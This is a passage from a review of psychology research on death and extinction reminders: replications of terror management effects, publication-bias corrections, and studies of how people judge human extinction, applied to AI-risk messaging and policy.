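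That last estimate is close to the 0.07 from Many Labs 4, so a very small effect may well exist. Detecting an effect of 0.09 reliably would take about 1,900 people per group.

### Do the reminders bring death to mind?

According to the theory, writing about death makes death-related thoughts more accessible, which leads people to defend their worldview. All of these studies measured that defense, the last step. If the writing task doesn't make those thoughts more accessible, a failed replication reflects a problem with the task and provides little evidence about the theory.

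Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested the first step in the chain by repeating a 2012 experiment by David Trafimow and Jamie Hughes with 3,447 students in 22 labs across 11 countries. Students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then went straight to a word task, while others first read a news article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions about it. In the word task, students either made words from a string of letters, as in the 2012 experiment, or completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become death-related words.

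Students who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more fragments with death-related words than those who had written about dental pain (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.29). The standard deviation was around 1 in most labs, so d was roughly 0.17. The letter task showed a smaller difference in the same direction, 0.06 words. These results support the theory's starting point and make it harder to dismiss the other null results by saying that the writing task has no effect.

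The theory's proponents hold that people push thoughts of death away at first, and that these thoughts become more accessible after a delay. Rife and colleagues found the opposite among students who had written about death. Those who read the hotel article produced 0.20 fewer death-related words on the fragment task than those who did not.

If the delay made no difference to students who wrote about dental pain, a rough calculation from these two figures puts the increase in death-related words at about 0.27 without a delay and about 0.07 with one. Most of the increase had therefore disappeared by the time a standard experiment would measure patriotism.

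Given this finding, if accessibility drives worldview defence, the strongest effects should appear immediately, but researchers have mostly reported them after a delay. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary in the same journal, argues that terror management researchers introduced the rebound after the fact to explain this delay. Proponents could drop the rebound and say that people defend their worldview only once they have stopped thinking consciously about death, even if accessibility has faded by then, but they would need another explanation for the defence.

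Rife and colleagues offered two explanations for their results. The first is that the theory is right but the usual writing task is too weak, since it is hard to believe that a difference of a fifth of a word would change anyone's view of their country. This would explain the failed replications, but it also implies that the original experiments, which used the same task, should not have worked either. The second, more sceptical explanation is that writing about any topic, whether death or dental pain, makes related words easier to think of for a few minutes. The study can't show which is right because its word tasks counted only words about death.

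The experiment also ran for about a year from spring 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many students in the control group may already have been thinking about death, which could have made the difference between the groups smaller than usual.

### Correcting a biased literature

To judge whether a handful of failed replications outweighs hundreds of successes, we need to estimate what the successes would look like if every study had been available. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, using between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis.

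An ordinary average of published results can be large even when the true effect is zero. The experiments in their review had about 28 people per group on average. In a study of that size, an estimated effect must reach about 0.54 to be statistically significant. Suppose 400 teams test for an effect that doesn't exist. By chance, about ten of them will get a significant result in the predicted direction, each with an estimate of at least 0.54. If only those ten publish, a meta-analysis will show ten successes out of ten and a fairly large average effect.

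Statisticians have several ways to detect and correct for this, each of which relies on a different trace that missing studies leave behind.

Large studies give precise estimates and tend to be published whatever they find, while small ones tend to be published only if they happen to find a large effect. If small studies report much bigger effects than large ones, some small studies with weaker results probably went unpublished. A method called PET-PEESE corrects for this by fitting a line that relates each study's effect to its imprecision, then extending the line to a hypothetical study with no sampling error. The effect at that point is the corrected estimate. A simpler method, WAAP-WLS, bases its estimate on the studies large enough to detect the effect reliably.

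A selection model estimates how much less likely a non-significant result is to be published than a significant one. It then gives extra weight to the published non-significant results to compensate for the missing ones.

The p-curve method estimates the average power of a set of studies from the distribution of their significant p-values. If there is no effect, a significant p-value is as likely to fall between 0.04 and 0.05 as between 0 and 0.01, whereas a real effect makes very small p-values more common. Because the method uses only significant results, it doesn't matter how many nonsignificant results are missing.

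The z-curve method converts each result into a z-score, the estimate divided by its standard error. A score above 1.96 is significant. The method uses the distribution of the significant scores to estimate the average power of the significant studies, and then of all the studies that researchers ran, including unpublished ones.

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who helped develop z-curve, had already looked for this last sign in *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022). He extracted 4,014 test results from 259 articles and found that the z-scores peaked at 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance. A preference for significant results among journals and researchers would explain a peak there better than the effects themselves would.

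Chen and colleagues got very different results depending on the method. The table uses the figures Schimmack quotes in *R.I.P Terror Management* and *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*.

| Method | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PET-PEESE | Average effect (g) | −0.20 to −0.03 |
| Selection model | Average effect (g) | 0.36 |
| p-curve | Average power of significant studies | 25% (21% to 29%) |
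| z-curve | Average power of significant studies | 19% (13% to 26%) |
| z-curve | Average power of all studies, including unpublished ones | 8% (5% to 17%) |

Taken literally, the PET-PEESE result means that death reminders weaken people's defence of their worldview, which is implausible. The method is known to overcorrect in some conditions, and Chen and colleagues thought those conditions probably applied here. The selection model gives an average effect about half as large as the uncorrected one. If its assumptions hold, the true effects vary widely between experiments, from about −1 to 1.8.

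The power figures mean that if researchers repeated one of the significant studies exactly, with the same number of participants, they would have a one in four or one in five chance of another significant result. So we should expect many failed replications even if some of the original effects are real.

### Two readings of the same review

Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the studies reflect nonzero effects, but that the effects vary widely, most studies are too small and many individual findings may be spurious. They noted that studies published after psychology began to reform its methods in 2011 provide somewhat stronger evidence. They also advised replicators to follow expert guidance strictly and to plan for a correlation of 0.18 (a d of about 0.37), with 200 people per group.

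Schimmack reads the evidence much more harshly. In *R.I.P Terror Management*, he argues mainly from the z-curve estimate of 8% for all studies, whose confidence interval reaches down to 5%, the proportion of significant results that chance alone would produce. He concludes that more than 800 studies have not ruled out that all their significant findings are false positives. He does not claim to have shown that they are, and his estimate of the share of false positives runs from 20% to 100%. He adds that even if some effects are real, nobody can tell which, apart from perhaps 15 studies whose extremely strong results could also come from errors or fraud.

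In the later *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, Schimmack alleges that Chen and colleagues treated F-values as t-values when they calculated effect sizes. Researchers comparing two groups may report either value, and F is the square of t. With 28 people per group, a t of 2.5 corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 0.67, but treating the matching F of 6.25 as a t would inflate d to 1.67.

Chen and colleagues had coded the results separately for their z-curve analysis, apparently without this error. When Schimmack applied the other methods to those data, the disagreement largely went away. The selection model gave an average effect of 0.17, z-curve gave 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19), and the regression method gave 0.05. The large variation between studies shrank too. These results fit his broader argument in *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse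 Meta-Analyses* (2025) that correction methods disagree when the data violate their assumptions.

Schimmack's explanation is specific and accounts for both the strange range of effects and the conflict between methods. Others can check his explanation because Chen and colleagues shared their data. If he is right, Chen and colleagues' advice on sample size is too optimistic. An experiment with 200 people per group would have about a 95% chance of detecting the effect they suggest, but only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17.

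Schimmack is defending a method he helped invent, and z-curve has problems of its own, so there is reason not to accept his whole verdict. In *concerns about the z curve method* (2026), a critic reports simulations in which the method's 95% confidence interval for the average power of all studies contained the true value only 65% of the time. František Bartoš, who also helped develop z-curve, generally agreed but replied that the intervals become accurate as the number of results rises from 100 to 1,000. The terror management review is near the top of that range, so the criticism weakens Schimmack's case only a little.

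The number of significant results is also hard to explain by chance alone. If only one null experiment in 40 yields a significant result in the predicted direction, 800 such results would require 32,000 experiments, and researchers plainly didn't run that many. They could have reached 800 with far fewer if they tried several outcomes, subgroups or analyses in each experiment and reported the one that gave a significant result. But a small true effect combined with some of this flexibility explains the record at least as well, and it matches the estimates of 0.07 and 0.09 from the large replications.

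Some researchers who built the case for the theory now accept part of the criticism. Brian Burke, who led the large favourable meta-analyses of 2010 and 2013, also co-wrote *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, a meta-analysis of the claim that people who think about death follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The 64 effects averaged 0.34, but he and his co-authors found signs of publication bias or flexible analysis, and their corrected estimates were smaller.

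Other supporters put more weight on how researchers run the experiments. An earlier preregistered analysis of 860 studies, also called *Managing the terror of publication bias*, found higher power in experiments with more than one delay between the reminder and the main measure. If that pattern is real, it is hard to reconcile with the finding that death-related thoughts fade during a delay. A multi-lab experiment that varied the delay and measured both the accessibility of death-related thoughts and worldview defence would test this directly.

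### What can still be claimed about political judgment

Writing about one's own death makes death-related words come to mind slightly more easily for a few minutes. It may also make people slightly more favourable to those who praise their country, by perhaps 0.1 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who had written about death would be more favourable than 54% of the control group, instead of the 50% expected if there were no effect.

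None of these replications repeated the Bush experiments, so the case against those experiments is indirect. They used the same writing task with small groups of students and found an effect of about 2.2, while the larger studies of patriotism found almost nothing. A charismatic president in wartime might provoke a stronger reaction than an anonymous essay, but a reaction twenty times stronger is very unlikely. Until someone repeats the Bush experiments with a large preregistered sample, they are poor evidence that fear of death can swing an election.

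An average effect near zero could still hide opposite effects on conservatives and liberals. Sætrevik and Sjåstad checked for this in their American experiment and found no sign that the effect depended on political views. Opposite effects should also have made answers more spread out in the group that thought about death. If half the people had shifted up by half a standard deviation and the rest down by the same amount, the standard deviation would have risen from 1.95 to about 2.2, but it was 1.99.

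This removes most of the support for the prediction that a death reminder would make Democrats and Republicans support their own party's AI proposals more strongly. The effect could still exist but be small. If the reminder moved Democrats towards a Democratic governor's licensing scheme by 0.1 and Republicans away from it by the same amount, a researcher would need about 3,100 participants to detect the difference reliably.

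All of these replications concern reminders of one's own death, and none tested a message about human extinction.

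## Experiments that remind people of extinction itself

Researchers have run only a few experiments in which people think about the end of humanity rather than their own death. The results conflict, and none is as strong as the evidence from the large replications. The experiments are still worth examining because terror management theory gives a specific reason to expect thoughts of extinction to have a different effect from thoughts of one's own death.

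### Why extinction might not act like one's own death

*Investigating the Role of Normative Support in Atheists' Perceptions of Meaning* explains that people can hope to outlast death literally, through an immortal soul, or symbolically, through a legacy. A legacy needs survivors, such as readers for a novelist or a nation to honour a dead soldier, and extinction would leave none. *The influence of mortality reminders on cultural in‐group versus out‐group takeaway food*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, describes people as seeking value within a "seemingly permanent cultural system", but extinction would end all such systems at once.

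The theory therefore allows opposite predictions. Extinction threatens both a person's life and the culture that makes death bearable, so people might defend that culture more strongly. *The greedy I that gives* summarises earlier research that supports part of this reasoning by showing that threats to people's worldview or self-esteem bring thoughts of death closer to mind. But defending a nation is a poor way to outlast death if the nation is going to disappear too, so people might defend it less.

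People might also protect their hopes by refusing to believe that humanity will end. This response would matter most for AI, because it concerns the risk itself rather than one's country.

The theory is compatible with all of these outcomes, so the experiments are more useful as evidence of what people do than as tests of the theory.

### Watching the apocalypse

Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025), in *Apocalypse Now*, showed participants an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video. They crossed the videos with a death reminder, so some viewers of each video also thought about their own death. The destructive video is an important control because an apocalyptic video is likely to be upsetting, and without a comparable video, any effect could come from the destruction alone rather than from extinction.

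Death-thought accessibility was highest among people who saw the apocalyptic video and received the death reminder. On the usual account, these people should also have defended their worldview most strongly, but their worldview defence was lower. *Thoughts of Human Extinction under Mortality Salience Reduce Worldview Defense* (Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast, 2024), a conference poster about what appears to be the same experiment, added that the destructive video did not produce this combination.

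Rihs and colleagues concluded that thoughts of extinction strengthen people's immediate defences against death but weaken later ones, because a doomed culture offers no symbolic immortality. The first part is odd, because a high accessibility score is not itself a defence.

The increase in the accessibility of death-related thoughts is the easier result to believe. Rife and colleagues found a small increase after the writing task alone, and people who also watch a film about the end of humanity have another reason to think of death-related words.

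The drop in worldview defence is harder to establish because it is an interaction, meaning that the death reminder has one effect after one video and a different effect after another. The abstract gives the direction of the result but not the sample size or the size of the effect, and interactions need very large samples. To compare the effect of a death reminder after two videos, researchers need four groups, and for 80% power the number of people in each is roughly

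n ≈ 31.4 / Δ²

where Δ is the difference between the two effects, in standard deviations. This is twice the number per group that a simple comparison requires, and there are twice as many groups. If the two effects differ by 0.5, the researchers need about 125 people per group, or 500 in all.

The large replications make this problem worse, because they suggest that a death reminder strengthens worldview defence by 0.1 at most. That leaves very little added defence for an apocalyptic video to remove. Even if the video cancelled the effect completely, Δ would be at most 0.1, and detecting a Δ of 0.1 would take about 3,100 people per group. A smaller experiment could detect the drop only if the death reminder worked unusually well in that laboratory, if the video pushed people's defence below its ordinary level, or by chance.

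The second possibility doesn't depend on terror management theory. People who have just imagined human extinction may think of humanity as a single group and care less about which country someone praises. To separate this explanation from the loss of symbolic immortality, researchers could show people a film in which humanity narrowly survives a common danger. That film should also make them think of humanity as one group, but it would show their culture surviving.

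It would also help to compare the apocalyptic and destructive videos directly, because the difference between them may be due to chance even if only one produces a significant effect. Nobody has yet replicated the result, so for now it is little more than a good reason to run a larger experiment.

### Writing about the end of the world

Treger and colleagues compared thinking about extinction with thinking about one's own death in the first of the five studies that produced their null results. They recruited 203 Americans online, with an average age of 38, and paid each of them 35 cents. They randomly assigned 55 people to write about their own death, 60 about losing all their friends and family, 41 about dental pain, and 47 about the end of the world, in which "all human life suddenly comes to an end". The researchers expected writing about the end of the world or the loss of all relationships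 to strengthen worldview defence about as much as writing about one's own death does.

Participants then set bail of up to $1,000 for a woman accused of prostitution, much as the judges had in the original 1989 experiment. They also rated the writer of an essay criticising the United States. Those who had written about their own death set an average bail of $383, compared with $328 for everyone else, but the difference was not significant (g = 0.19, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.50). The two groups gave the essay's writer almost identical average ratings, 3.55 and 3.56 on a seven-point scale.

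"Everyone else" here includes the people who wrote about extinction. Treger and colleagues merged the three other topics into one comparison group because answers did not differ significantly between them, and they gave no separate averages for extinction. With 47 people writing about extinction and 41 about dental pain, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

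One result did differ between people reminded of extinction and people reminded of death. In an analysis that included age, people who had written about the end of the world rated the critical author 2.14 points lower than those who had written about their own death (p = 0.045). Taken at face value, this means thinking about extinction strengthened worldview defence, the opposite of what Rihs and colleagues found.

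A gap of 2.14 points is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages above. It is probably an estimate for someone aged zero, although the youngest participant was 18. The analysis allowed the effect of the writing topic to vary with age, and in such a model the reported gap applies to age zero unless the researchers first subtract the average age from everyone's age. They probably did not, since the gap's standard error was 1.06, about three times what groups of this size would normally produce and almost exactly what the formula gives without that adjustment. The model as a whole was also not significant (p = 0.13), so this result should carry no weight.

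The other four studies had no extinction group, but they show what results the same researchers got with the standard measure. On that measure, a lower rating of the anti-American author means stronger worldview defence.

| Study | People rating the author | Comparison topics | Rating after writing about death | Rating after comparison topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | Extinction, loss of all relationships, dental pain | 3.55 | 3.56 |
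| 2 | 103 | Dental pain | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 230 | Dental pain | 4.14 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 178 | Romantic break-up, browsing the internet | 3.97 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 90 | Television, uncertainty, social pain | 4.88 | 5.18 |

Only the third difference is significant (p = 0.009), and it is the opposite of what the theory predicts: people who had thought about death were kinder to the critic. In the fifth study, another 93 people rated the author of a pro-American essay. Those who had written about death rated this author lower than those who had written about television (p = 0.007), which is also the opposite of the prediction.

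Treger and colleagues also pooled their data. The average effect was close to zero across 1,255 responses about bail, the critical author and fear (p = 0.62), and across 651 ratings of the critical author alone (p = 0.74).

Treger and colleagues looked for kinds of people whom the reminder might have affected, and found a few. In the first study, among people who had written about death, those with higher self-esteem rated the critic more harshly. The other participants showed no such pattern. According to the theory, self-esteem protects people from the fear of death, so those with more of it should have been less harsh, but Treger and colleagues interpreted the result as support for the theory. They acknowledged that so many exploratory tests were likely to produce some significant results by chance.

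None of the five studies was preregistered, because the researchers had planned to extend the theory, not to test whether its basic effect replicates. The first four ran online, where the researchers couldn't control how long participants took between the writing and the ratings. That can't explain the result of the fifth, because most of its participants came to a laboratory.

They also suggest that people who are lukewarm about a value may not defend it, whatever they have just written about. The essays are mainly about the American dream of getting ahead through hard work, and participants' agreement with American values averaged only about 4 on a seven-point scale. This possibility is more troubling for research on extinction, because an experiment that uses these essays could find no effect even if the threat of extinction does make people defend the things they care about.

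### Refusing to believe the prediction

Five studies by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, are closer to the question of AI risk because they measured a judgment about the danger, whereas Rihs and Treger and their colleagues measured loyalty to a culture. Participants read an article predicting the end of humanity, and the researchers measured how far they accepted the prediction.

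In the first two studies, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than others did. This fits the theory, because a soul would survive the end of the world, unlike a literary reputation. The second study, with 81 people, included an unrelated scientific article to check whether believers simply trust such articles more. Believers and non-believers accepted that one about equally, according to Levesque (2016), who reported on the research for the psychology news site PsyPost.

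The unrelated article doesn't rule out every other explanation. Many religions teach that the world will end, and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* describes research that found this belief to be surprisingly common in America. A believer might accept the article because it matches what they learned in church, whether or not believing in a soul makes them feel safe. Researchers can't randomly assign people to believe in a soul, so this part of the evidence remains a correlation.

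The last three studies did use random assignment. In the third, some of the 80 participants first filled in a questionnaire that made them think about symbolic immortality. Among participants who believed in a soul, those who filled it in agreed less with the prediction than those who did not. Lifshin and colleagues reasoned that most believers also want to leave a mark on the world, and that thinking about this hope gives them something to lose.

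The fourth study, with 144 people, compared thinking about symbolic immortality, meaning what one leaves behind, with thinking about one's own death or dental pain. Soul believers agreed with the article significantly less after thinking about symbolic immortality than after either of the other topics. So the effect depended on thinking about symbolic immortality, and a reminder of death did not reproduce it.

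Participants may also have resisted the article because they did not want to imagine their families dying. In the fifth study, with 74 people, the researchers therefore moved the catastrophe to between 50 and 200 years in the future and found the same pattern. Lifshin told Levesque that this delay would spare even participants' future children and grandchildren. That seems doubtful if the catastrophe came after only 50 years, because a child born a few years after the study would then be middle-aged.

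If these results are real, they clearly show distorted risk judgment. A questionnaire about one's legacy contains no information about whether humanity will survive, yet it changed how strongly people believed that humanity would end. It made them less willing to acknowledge the danger, which is the opposite of the effect that critics of extinction talk usually fear.

The small samples are a reason for caution. If about half the participants were firm believers, each of the last three studies compared groups of roughly 20 believers. With a true effect of 0.5, a study of that size has about a one in three chance of finding a significant result, and the chance that all three would find one is less than one in 20. Either the true effect is very large or the published results are more consistently significant than they should be. Many Labs 4 and the other large replications did not test this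 effect, so their null results don't count against it directly, but the studies that found it come from the same period and research tradition as the experiments that failed to replicate.

Accepting a prediction is also different from wanting to prevent the predicted event. According to the theory, people who believe in souls can accept the end of humanity because it threatens them less. They might therefore consider an AI catastrophe more likely than other people do and still see less urgency in regulating AI.

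### Reminders of climate change

The most worrying result for anyone who uses catastrophe to argue for a policy comes from an October 2024 conference abstract, King and Williamson's *The Existential Threat of Climate Change*. They gave 273 college-age people reminders of death or of climate change. Both reminders weakened pro-environmental attitudes and made participants more inclined to degrade groups other than their own.

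The climate change message in the new study backfired, making students care less about the environment. However, earlier research summarised by Nordmo and Norman found that death reminders increased support for environmental protection among people who already valued it. Both findings could be true if few of the students in the new study held such values, but that would be surprising at their age.

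The abstract gives no effect sizes. With three equal groups of about 91 people, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more, several times the size of the effects on patriotism found in large replications. The climate reminder also may not have reminded people of extinction, since someone can read about floods and heatwaves without considering that humanity might end. The destructive video in the experiment by Rihs and colleagues shows why that distinction could matter. Until a full report gives the effect sizes and the wording of the reminders, the study is useful only as a lead for further research.

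### How much of this carries over to AI policy

None of these experiments measured opinions on AI policy. The closest outcomes were agreement with a prediction and attitudes to the environment, and the rest concerned bail, essays and other groups of people. Any conclusion about AI policy must therefore be extrapolated from these outcomes, and the results conflict on the direction of any effect.

An advocate for a treaty between the United States and China to limit the training of very powerful AI systems might warn that AI could kill everyone. If thinking about extinction makes people less attached to their own nation, as Rihs and colleagues found, the warning might make Americans more willing to accept a deal with a rival. But if the warning makes people more hostile to outsiders, as in King and Williamson's study, it could turn them against the deal. Treger and colleagues' null results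 suggest that it might do neither. The evidence is too thin to choose among these possibilities, although the large replications make a big effect on national loyalty the least likely.

The experiment also differs from ordinary reading about AI. The drop in worldview defence appeared among people who had both watched the apocalyptic video and thought separately about their own death. Someone reading an article about AI isn't asked to write about what will happen to their body after they die. The article may still make them think of their own death, since human extinction would include them, but probably less vividly.

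A more important difference is that the soul-belief studies used an article predicting that humanity will end, while an article about AI policy usually says that humanity could end unless governments act. Under the theory, defending a doomed culture is futile, and denial may be the only comfort left. But if people can still save their culture, supporting a rule that would save it is a way to protect their own symbolic immortality, so those who care most about their legacy should be the strongest supporters. A result from a hopeless prediction may therefore not apply to a warning that offers a remedy, and might even reverse.

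Lifshin and colleagues' results suggest an experiment that AI researchers could run cheaply. Suppose a campaign first asks readers to think about their grandchildren and what they will leave behind, then tells them that AI could kill everyone. If the effect is real, religious readers should find the warning less credible than they would without the opening, though it could still increase their support for a policy to reduce the danger. A study would need to measure belief in the danger and support for the policy separately, and ask participants beforehand whether they believe in a soul.

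The experiment would also need to compare a disaster that ends humanity with one that kills most people but leaves survivors who rebuild. Most of this work lacks that comparison. Both versions would bring death to mind, and they could describe the same AI system and propose the same law. A difference in support for the law would then come from extinction itself.

In May 2025, the Oregon Research Institute began a project called *The End of the World*. It plans to run nationally representative surveys and experiments on how Americans respond to human extinction and to the global catastrophes that could cause it, including tests of risk messages. The institute calls the existing scientific literature "scanty", and the project may provide better data.

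## How people weigh extinction when asked to think it through

The experiments in the last two sections tested whether thinking about death or extinction changes people's other judgments. Moral psychologists have also asked people directly how bad extinction would be, compared with a disaster that leaves survivors. People's answers depend heavily on whether they are thinking about the generations that would never exist.

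### Parfit's comparison

The question comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He assumed that each outcome is worse than the one before and asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and 99% dead, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

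His reason was how long the future could be. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were one day, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far. Humanity could still have the rest of that history after a war that killed 99% of people, but not after one that killed everyone.

Parfit thought people with very different values could agree with him. Utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness would regret the loss of the happiness that people who never lived would have had. Others care little about total happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead.

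A person can also reject his ranking without making a mistake. They might think that a catastrophe is bad because of what it does to its victims, and that people who never exist are not victims. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's version of this view, that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

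### Testing it

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about most people on samples from Britain and the United States, and then on Oxford students. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, and they did not specify the type of catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and everyone dying last then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

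The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in another, it left people unable to have children. A third kept the human deaths but asked participants to remember "the long-term consequences", adding that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died.

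In the last version, if anyone survived, humanity would eventually live for a very long time in a utopia without war, crime or depression, "better than today in every conceivable way". If everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever.

The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
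|---|---|---|---|
| People die, nothing added | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| People die, with reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| People die, with utopia if anyone survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most people disagreed with Parfit, as he had expected. The reminder raised the share who agreed with him by 27 percentage points in Britain (95% confidence interval roughly 18 to 36) and by 21 points in the United States (roughly 11 to 31). On the scale used in the experiments on death reminders, these effects are about d = 0.6, several times larger than the effect of about 0.1 that writing about death may have on patriotism. All the differences from the plain version were statistically significant except that of the sterilisation version in the United States (p = 0.059).

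The researchers preregistered the British and American studies, and the main pattern appeared in both. The paper wrongly gives a chi-square of 30.3 for the comparison between the utopia and plain versions in Britain. The counts imply about 120, which strengthens the result.

Leaving out people who gave an unexpected ranking is a bigger concern, because the wording could affect who remained. Among Oxford students, 34% of those who read the plain version gave such a ranking, compared with 15% of those who read about utopia. Some may have thought that surviving among billions of dead would be worse than a quick end for everyone. But the results hold if these people are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad. In Britain, the share who found it uniquely bad is then 19% for the plain version, 39% with the reminder and 67% with utopia.

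### Why the answers moved

A simple model shows what could produce these answers. Let D be the badness of everyone alive dying, L the badness of losing all later generations, and q the probability that humanity never recovers after 80% of people die. Going from no catastrophe to 80% dead then costs 0.8D + qL, and going from 80% to 100% dead costs another 0.2D + (1 − q)L. The last step is the larger one if

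(1 − 2q)L > 0.6D

If survivors of a catastrophe are certain to recover, a person will find extinction uniquely bad as long as losing the future is more than 60% as bad as everyone dying. But if the chance that they never recover is above one half, no amount of concern for future generations will make extinction uniquely bad. Someone who cares a great deal about those generations but doubts that the survivors could rebuild should therefore give the same answer as someone who never thought about them.

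Schubert and colleagues argued that people focus on the immediate suffering, because more of them found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when nobody died. In the model, both changes make D smaller. The researchers also argued that people neglect the long-term consequences, since a short reminder changed so many answers.

The second conclusion has better support than the first. People are used to thinking of zebras as a species that conservationists try to save, so the zebra version may have done more than reduce sympathy for the victims. The sterilisation version mentions children, which could bring the next generation to mind. Either version could have worked partly by directing attention to the future.

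The results also suggest that extinction does not usually put people in the special frame of mind that Yudkowsky feared. Most people who read the plain version seem to have treated the death of everyone as a somewhat larger disaster than the death of 80%. However, that version used the phrase "kills 100% of the world's population" and not the word "extinction". The reminder used the word and also explained what extinction would mean for the future, so the study can't separate the effect of the word from that of the explanation. The explanation is the more likely cause, but confirming this would have required a version that added only the word.

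### Correcting an oversight or steering the answer?

Whether the reminder improved people's judgment matters for AI policy, because advocates can choose whether to mention future generations. In a talk about the research, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) said that the reminder "didn't really add any new information" and only pointed out inferences that participants could have made themselves. On this view, people who answered the version without the reminder had overlooked something they consider important.

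When Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be bad, the most popular included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. People evidently recognise the long-term reasons when they see them, even if they don't think of them unprompted.

The nine experiments by Caviola and colleagues, with 5,776 participants, suggest that most people don't share Narveson's neutrality either. Participants thought it was good to create new happy people, and prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for populations with greater total welfare. But they wanted more happy people than unhappy people before they would call a population good overall, so someone who expects a miserable future could still think little would be lost through extinction. Stijn Bruers, who reviewed the work for The Unjournal, which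 commissions public evaluations of research, had only weak confidence in the finding about neutrality and expected the answers to depend heavily on which populations people compare.

Schubert and colleagues also suggested that careful thinkers are more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, because people who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers made that judgment more often. The evidence is weak because the association appears small and people who do well on such tests may also differ in their values or education. The odds ratio was 1.2 in the American sample. The paper gives 1.6 for the British sample, but the coefficient printed beside it, 0.15, corresponds to 1.16, so 1.6 is probably a typing error.

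The other reading is that participants followed a hint. The researchers told them in bold type to consider one side of the issue, then asked a question to which that side suggests an answer. In a commentary written after a quick skim of the paper, The Unjournal asked whether the utopia version is "leading the witness" and whether participants had other reasonable ways to view the choice. Schubert called the utopia version "a very strong manipulation" and acknowledged that a weaker one might persuade fewer people.

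At the same talk, an audience member asked whether the team had considered a prompt that emphasised suffering, and he said they had not. Such a prompt might remind people that if 80% of humanity died, there would be more than six billion victims, and the survivors would have lost almost everyone they knew. If this prompt lowered the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad by as much as the existing reminder raised it, people would seem to be following whichever hint they got.

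A fair test would also allow for a bad future. The reminder said that humanity could have a long future, but not that it could be an unhappy one. Coghlan's philosophy essay *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* describes a utilitarian view on which suffering that isn't outweighed by enjoyment would be even worse than the end of all sentient life.

The reminder and the utopia version should be judged separately. The reminder gave participants almost no information, but it drew their attention to what happens after a catastrophe, which is relevant to how bad the catastrophe is. This differs from writing about one's own death, which has no bearing on a prostitute's bail, so any effect it has on the bail people set is a distortion. Reminding people of a relevant fact can improve their judgment, so the change in their answers is not in itself a sign of distortion, though it may be larger than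 the change a balanced discussion would produce. Even after the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans kept the ordinary view, which suggests that many people hold it for a reason.

The utopia version added information by guaranteeing both recovery and a wonderful future. People can sensibly change their answer after learning this, but the new answer doesn't show what they think about the future they actually expect. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (r = 0.51).

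Schubert and colleagues also put the question to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Among those who read the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that people's answers are somewhat related to what they do with their lives. But the researchers recruited this group through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, where Parfit's argument is well known, so it had probably already persuaded many participants.

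Schubert and colleagues concluded that ordinary people's views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people have rarely thought about the question. That seems right, and it is consistent with both readings. The original team's repetitions of the ranking task are encouraging, but no independent team appears to have repeated it.

### From moral ranking to policy priorities

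Even a stable change in this ranking would not necessarily change what people want from governments. Someone who counts only deaths and someone who agrees with Parfit both have good reason to prefer a safety rule to no rule. They may disagree when choosing between two rules. Suppose one AI rule would cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by half a percentage point, and another would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 80% of people by a full point. With a world population of eight billion, the first would prevent 40 million expected deaths and the second 64 million. The person who counts only deaths should prefer the second rule, while the person who agrees with Parfit may prefer the first.

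Coleman and colleagues studied priorities more directly. About two thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants said extinction within a century would be bad. Both figures are lower than the 78% in the 2019 research, probably because people could also answer "neither good nor bad". The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among American participants and 15% among Chinese participants. But the median American participant thought the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention should become society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant thought it would have to reach 40%.

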